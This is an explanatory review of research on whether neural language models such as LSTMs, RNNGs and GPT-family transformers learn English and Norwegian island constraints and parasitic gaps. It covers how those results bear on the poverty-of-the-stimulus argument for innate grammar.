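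Chaves finds the networks' failure on clausal subjects surprising, because speakers reject gaps there more firmly than gaps in "whether" clauses, which the networks had apparently learned to avoid. But he also collected published sentences with gaps in infinitive subjects, including one about a bedroom "which to describe as small would be a gross understatement", where the gap follows "describe" in the subject "to describe __ as small". Since English text contains gaps in similar positions to those tested, a network trained on it might reasonably keep some expectation of them. The published examples do not show that the test sentences are acceptable, however, because they are relative clauses and the test sentences are embedded questions.

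### Does training on sentence structure help?

For *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, Wilcox and four colleagues trained three small networks on the same 950,000 words of news text, roughly a hundredth of what the Gulordava model had. An ordinary LSTM received only the words. The recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) and the ActionLSTM also received the boundaries and types of phrases, but not the positions of gaps. The RNNG compresses each finished phrase into a single unit, which brings related words closer together, while the ActionLSTM learns to predict phrase boundaries without compressing anything. In adjuncts, the RNNG's link disappeared, but the other two networks showed no fall. In "whether" clauses, none of the three showed an appreciable fall. In complex noun phrases attached to subjects, all three did. Wilcox and his colleagues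 consider their island results inconclusive, because the RNNG and the ActionLSTM lost the link after a single added clause even where there was no island. This problem affects the subject test less, because its gaps are in prepositional phrases and not in an extra clause. In that test, both networks trained on structure showed a significant fall for phrases attached to subjects and none for phrases attached to objects, the contrast that the Google and Gulordava models had missed in 2018. However, their link for objects was fairly weak to begin with, so a fall there would have been hard to detect. The LSTM showed a clear link in the forbidden position and none in the permitted one.

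## Do the results show that islands can be learned without innate grammar?

Nobody tells children that "I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted __ yesterday" is ungrammatical, and a child who never hears such a sentence has no obvious way of knowing whether it is forbidden or merely rare. Yet children grow up to reject much the same sentences as the adults around them. Noam Chomsky and many linguists after him concluded that some knowledge of grammar must be innate. They call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the "stimulus" being the language a child hears. In 2022, Wilcox and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

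1. Children learn their language either by general-purpose learning or by learning with a strong bias towards particular kinds of grammar.
2. The sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars.
3. Children consistently arrive at the grammar of their own language.
4. No general-purpose learning method favours that grammar over the others.
5. Children must therefore have a strong language-specific bias.

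The authors argue against premise 4, which a single counterexample would refute, and they think their networks provide one. Engineers have used the same kinds of network to model handwriting, the stock market and the structure of proteins, so nothing in the design seems specific to grammar. The four networks in the 2022 tests also process words in quite different ways but gave similar results. The authors infer that the networks learned islands because doing so helped them predict text, not because of a hidden bias in one design.

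Wilcox and his co-authors were more cautious at first. In 2018 they took their results as evidence that a learner needs no built-in preference for hierarchical structure, but added a caveat about the amount of training data. In 2019 they concluded that the networks had learned fine-grained rules for separate dependencies, since islands blocked the networks' expectations about gaps but not about gender, though some of the networks' behaviour was unlike people's. By 2022 they said that, for the structures the networks had learned, the results were "an empirical refutation" of the argument for innate grammar. The evidence was strongest for coordination, complex noun phrase, wh- and adjunct islands.

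Wilcox and colleagues claim only that one argument for innate grammar no longer works, not that children learn islands the way networks do. They also leave open why unrelated languages have similar islands. If only innate biases can explain those similarities, islands would still be good evidence for innate grammar. Wilcox and colleagues expect the strongest arguments on either side to come from comparing languages.

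In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues list three requirements for a counterexample to premise 4. The learner must be sufficiently general-purpose, it must have learned the correct generalization, and its training data must be a reasonable stand-in for what a child hears. Critics have mostly questioned whether language models meet the last two.

### Does knowing an island include knowing its exceptions?

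Chaves holds that nobody can credit a network with learning an island constraint until it has also learned where the constraint does not apply. He tested the Google and Gulordava models in three experiments, using the four-sentence design.

The first experiment used 18 sets of sentences with relative clauses after "there were", where English speakers accept gaps, as in "This was the problem which there were many mathematicians who worked on __ for years". Both models linked filler and gap, but the interaction was only about 1.5 bits, compared with about 4 bits in simple sentences. In the Google model, the filler had no reliable effect when there was no gap. Chaves considers this imperfect learning, but it could also be called a partial success, because a network that blocked every gap in a relative clause would have shown no link at all. The experiment can't show which description is right,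 because it has no matching relative clauses without "there were". The versions without a filler also began differently ("It was known that ..."), so the filler was not the only thing that changed.

For adjunct clauses, Chaves drew on an experiment in which 38 English speakers rated 24 questions on a five-point scale. Questions with "if" clauses, such as "What does Evan get grumpy if he is told to do __?", were rated highest, and those with "because" clauses lowest. He adapted the five highest-rated questions (mean 3.30) and the five lowest-rated (mean 1.95) for the networks. If the networks had learned the exceptions, the interaction should have been larger in the high-rated group. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both groups, although one high-rated condition came close to significance in the Gulordava model (p = 0.052). But with five items per group, the test could easily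 have missed a real difference, and a mean of 3.30 out of 5 is well short of full acceptance.

The third experiment tested negative islands. "I wonder how fast the owner of the truck has driven at __ during the race" is fine, but adding "not" before "driven" makes it odd, because there are countless speeds at which the owner did not drive. In 14 sets of sentences, "not" made no significant difference to either network. This result shows a limitation of the networks, but it does not contradict Wilcox and colleagues, who explicitly exclude islands that arise from meaning.

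Chaves also describes a study with Jillian Da Costa in which both networks failed to make a verb agree with its filler, as in "which lawyers I think you said were upset". He suspects that they learned surface regularities but not the mechanism behind them. However, he does not argue for innate grammar. He thinks many islands depend on meaning, context and knowledge of the world, none of which a network can learn from strings of words alone.

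His point about exceptions does matter for premise 4. A network that blocks every gap in an adjunct clause matches English speakers' judgments on the sentences Wilcox tested but not on some others, so strictly speaking it has learned one of the rival grammars in premise 2.

More recent networks better handle at least one kind of exception, gaps in certain phrases joined by "and", such as "what she looked down and saw __". Boguraev and Mahowald took 33 joined phrases, each rated by about twenty people, and measured the wh-licensing interaction in 25 transformers with between 70 million and 9 billion adjustable weights. The better people rated a phrase, the stronger the interaction tended to be, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. This is much better evidence than five items per group, and it shows that networks can learn an island as a matter of degree. However, part of the pattern may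 come from a simple cue, since the first verb in many of the accepted phrases takes no object. These models also had far more training text than any child hears, so their success is weak evidence about what a child's input would support.

### Can networks learn when a second gap rescues the first?

The most direct challenge comes from Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*. They tested two constructions in which a gap inside an island becomes acceptable because there is another gap elsewhere. In the first, called a parasitic gap, the gap inside a subject depends on a later one:

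- I know who John's attempt to call __ is going to annoy you soon. (ungrammatical)
- I know who John's attempt to call __ is going to annoy __ soon. (grammatical)

In the second, across-the-board movement, both of two joined phrases have a gap:

- I know who John met __ recently and is going to hug you soon. (ungrammatical)
- I know who John met __ recently and is going to hug __ soon. (grammatical)

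Lan and colleagues tested seven models. Two were trained on about 9 million words of speech to children. The others were the Gulordava model, a transformer trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text as the Gulordava model, and the large transformers GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J. They used templates to generate 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. A model passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "is going to annoy", however small the margin.

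GPT-3 passed on 40.9% of the parasitic gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets. None of the other six models got above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second, so they usually gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability. Some of these failures might be due to an ambiguity in the test sentences. In Lan and colleagues' main example, which opens "I know who John's talking to", "John's" could be short for "John is", and the sentence would then seem complete. But only 3 of the 28 subjects in their templates allow that reading.

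A more serious worry is that "you" is simply a very common word after "annoy". The authors therefore added versions with "that", in which a name fills the first gap ("I know that John's attempt to call Mary is going to annoy you soon"). They then asked whether the preference for a gap was stronger with a filler than without one:

[S(you | who) − S(soon | who)] − [S(you | that) − S(soon | that)] > 0

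Rearranging the inequality puts the wh-licensing interaction on the left side, so this second score is the share of sentence sets with a positive interaction. Most models did better on it than on the first score, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J had convincing results, and they were trained on the equivalent of more than ten thousand years of a child's language input.

A low score could mean that the training text contains too little evidence or that the networks can't learn such patterns at all. To find out which, Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer with 200 extra grammatical sentences per construction, built differently from the test sentences. The table gives the percentage of sets passed.

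| Construction | Test | Wikipedia only | With extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | "soon" more probable than "you" | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps | Positive interaction | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board | "soon" more probable than "you" | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board | Positive interaction | 56.7 | 97.2 |

Because a small addition to the training text helped so much, Lan and colleagues conclude that the network could learn the patterns and that the original text contained too little evidence of them. If adults know the patterns anyway, they must have brought something of their own to the task. Lan and colleagues argue that this something favours the right grammar, but they do not insist that it is specific to language.

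The case that networks had not mastered filler-gap dependencies as a whole is strong, but the case that the input is too poor is weaker, and the authors call it tentative. They retrained one network once, and even after retraining it rarely preferred the grammatical continuation for parasitic gaps. They also concede that the original text might contain indirect evidence that a better general-purpose learner could use. Failures therefore can't prove premise 4, however many there are, though a success can refute it.

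In their 2022 paper, Wilcox and colleagues discuss parasitic gaps only as a possible problem for their method. English allows parasitic gaps in adjunct clauses too, so a network that modeled English perfectly should assign some probability to gaps there. They respond that such gaps normally need an earlier gap, which none of their test sentences had. This answers the objection to their measurements but does not show that the networks had learned the exception.

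When Wilcox did test the exception, parasitic gaps, GPT-2 failed. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues report that in sentences like "I know who the nurse admitted __ after she inspected __ yesterday", the filler made no difference at the second gap. They take this as a failure of learning. They conclude that successes restrict premise 4 to fewer phenomena, which is a milder claim than "refutation". They also suggest that where networks fail, people may rely on meaning or processing limits instead of purely syntactic learning. If so, a failure on parasitic gaps need not be evidence for innate grammar.

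### Do networks learn one rule or many?

Linguists usually treat questions as one of several constructions that share the filler-gap dependency and its islands. Others are clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today"), topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought __ today") and tough-movement ("These snacks are tough to buy __ here"). A learner that treats them all as cases of the same dependency can apply what it learns from common constructions to rare ones, while one that treats them separately needs enough examples of each.

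Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested which kind of learner the Gulordava model is. They retrained it on its original text plus 864 simple cleft sentences, half with a gap and half without, and tested it on all four constructions. The extra clefts improved its treatment of islands in clefts, and in questions the filler no longer had a clear effect on a gap inside an island. But the network became less sensitive to islands in tough-movement, and it still had not learned the basic link between filler and gap in topicalization. Training on another 864 sentences with topicalization taught it that a gap needs a filler, but not that a filler needs a gap. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately from superficial properties of the text.

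Wilcox and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that even if a network learned the constraints only for embedded questions, the result would still show that those constraints are learnable. They also cited Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin (2022), who found island effects in other constructions. Howitt and colleagues cite the same work for its finding that success varies with how common a construction is. The two readings are compatible, but learning the constraints one construction at a time weakens the case against premise 4, because a child may hear very few examples of the rarer constructions.

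Howitt and colleagues also found a problem with counting an island as learned whenever the interaction falls. Before the retraining, the network passed this test for clefts, but the fall came entirely from the sentences with a gap. In sentences without a gap, the filler made an object less surprising when it should have made it more surprising, and the island did not change this. Plotting the two wh-effects separately, as Wilcox and his co-authors did in 2022, reveals such cases, which a verdict based only on the interaction would miss.

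Studies of what happens inside transformers give a more favourable picture. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, copied internal activity between sentences and found a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies in the early to middle layers. Manipulating its components improved the models' performance on acceptability tests. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the retraining results, which come from an older kind of network. A network might also learn to use one mechanism for several constructions after seeing many examples of each, but still fail to extend it to a new construction after a few hundred examples.

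Kumon and Yanaka also warn about distributed alignment search, a method that trains an intervention to change a model's predictions, because they found that it can fit a narrow set of sentences too closely. Boguraev and Mahowald used this method to look for the mechanism that blocks gaps in joined phrases. They trained the intervention on some phrases that people accept and some that they reject, then tested it on others. The part of the models' internal activity that it identified tracked how strongly the models linked filler and gap across all the phrases, including those left out of training. Testing on new phrases makes overfitting a less likely explanation for this result, but all the phrases were verb phrases joined by "and".

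### Does the same kind of learning work in Norwegian?

If learners acquire islands from the text they receive, they should acquire different islands where their languages differ. In *Learning the (un)attested*, Kobzeva (2025) used two kinds of model to test this on Norwegian, which allows some gaps in embedded questions that English forbids.

The first was a symbolic model that Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse had designed for English. It receives sentences that already have a grammatical analysis and records the phrases between each filler and its gap. It divides each path into overlapping sequences of three labels and multiplies their probabilities, so a single rare sequence makes the whole path improbable. Kobzeva gave it Norwegian speech to children, with a richer grammatical analysis that allowed sequences of two labels. The model learned that relative clauses can have a gap inside an embedded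 question, because the input contained examples, but it failed on embedded questions about the subject, which are also grammatical, because the input contained none. The model is also a poor counterexample to premise 4, because somebody must first supply the grammatical analysis.

Neural networks do not need such an analysis. Kobzeva and her co-authors trained LSTMs and small transformers on Norwegian and English Wikipedia. The networks learned to treat subjects as islands in both languages and "whether" clauses as islands only in English. The Norwegian text contained few examples of gaps inside embedded questions, so the networks may have generalized from other constructions, but the study does not show how.

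Unlike speakers, they also linked a filler to its gap much less strongly across several clauses when each clause began with the equivalent of "that". The English networks also accepted some subject gaps inside embedded questions that English speakers reject. Kobzeva concludes that general-purpose learning can recover some differences between languages, but that the evidence does not yet show that such learning is enough. Her results still count against the idea that the English networks succeeded only because of something peculiar to English.

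### Is a child's share of text enough?

In 2022, Wilcox and colleagues dismissed the worry about data size because the Gulordava model, trained on about as much language as an 8-year-old has heard, had done about as well as GPT-3. But *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), which Wilcox co-wrote, cites studies showing that children are sensitive to some islands as early as age 3. The comparison with an 8-year-old also rests on a high estimate of how much children hear. Estimates of the total by age 5 range from 6 million to 60 million words, and Yang and colleagues treat 100 million as the experience of a young adolescent.

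They therefore trained transformers, LSTMs and simple word-sequence models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, including speech to children, and most of the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. The tests cover wh-, adjunct and complex noun phrase islands, and three other standard examples of the poverty of the stimulus, such as how to form a yes-no question from a sentence with two auxiliary verbs.

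The neural networks generalized better than chance from only 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Yang and colleagues also cite Chang and colleagues (2025), whose models failed to learn wh- and adjunct islands from 10 to 100 million words under a stricter test. Wilcox and his co-authors had included both among the four islands for which they claimed the strongest results in 2022, so the amount of data and the strictness of the test evidently matter more than they had allowed.

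Wilcox's position has become more qualified as a result. Yang and colleagues say their findings challenge the claim that innate syntax is "the only possible route to generalization", but also that learning as efficiently as children do requires biases their models lacked. They tried adding three biases, two specific to language and one general. All three improved the models' grammar overall, but none consistently helped with the phenomena that the poverty of the stimulus argument is about.
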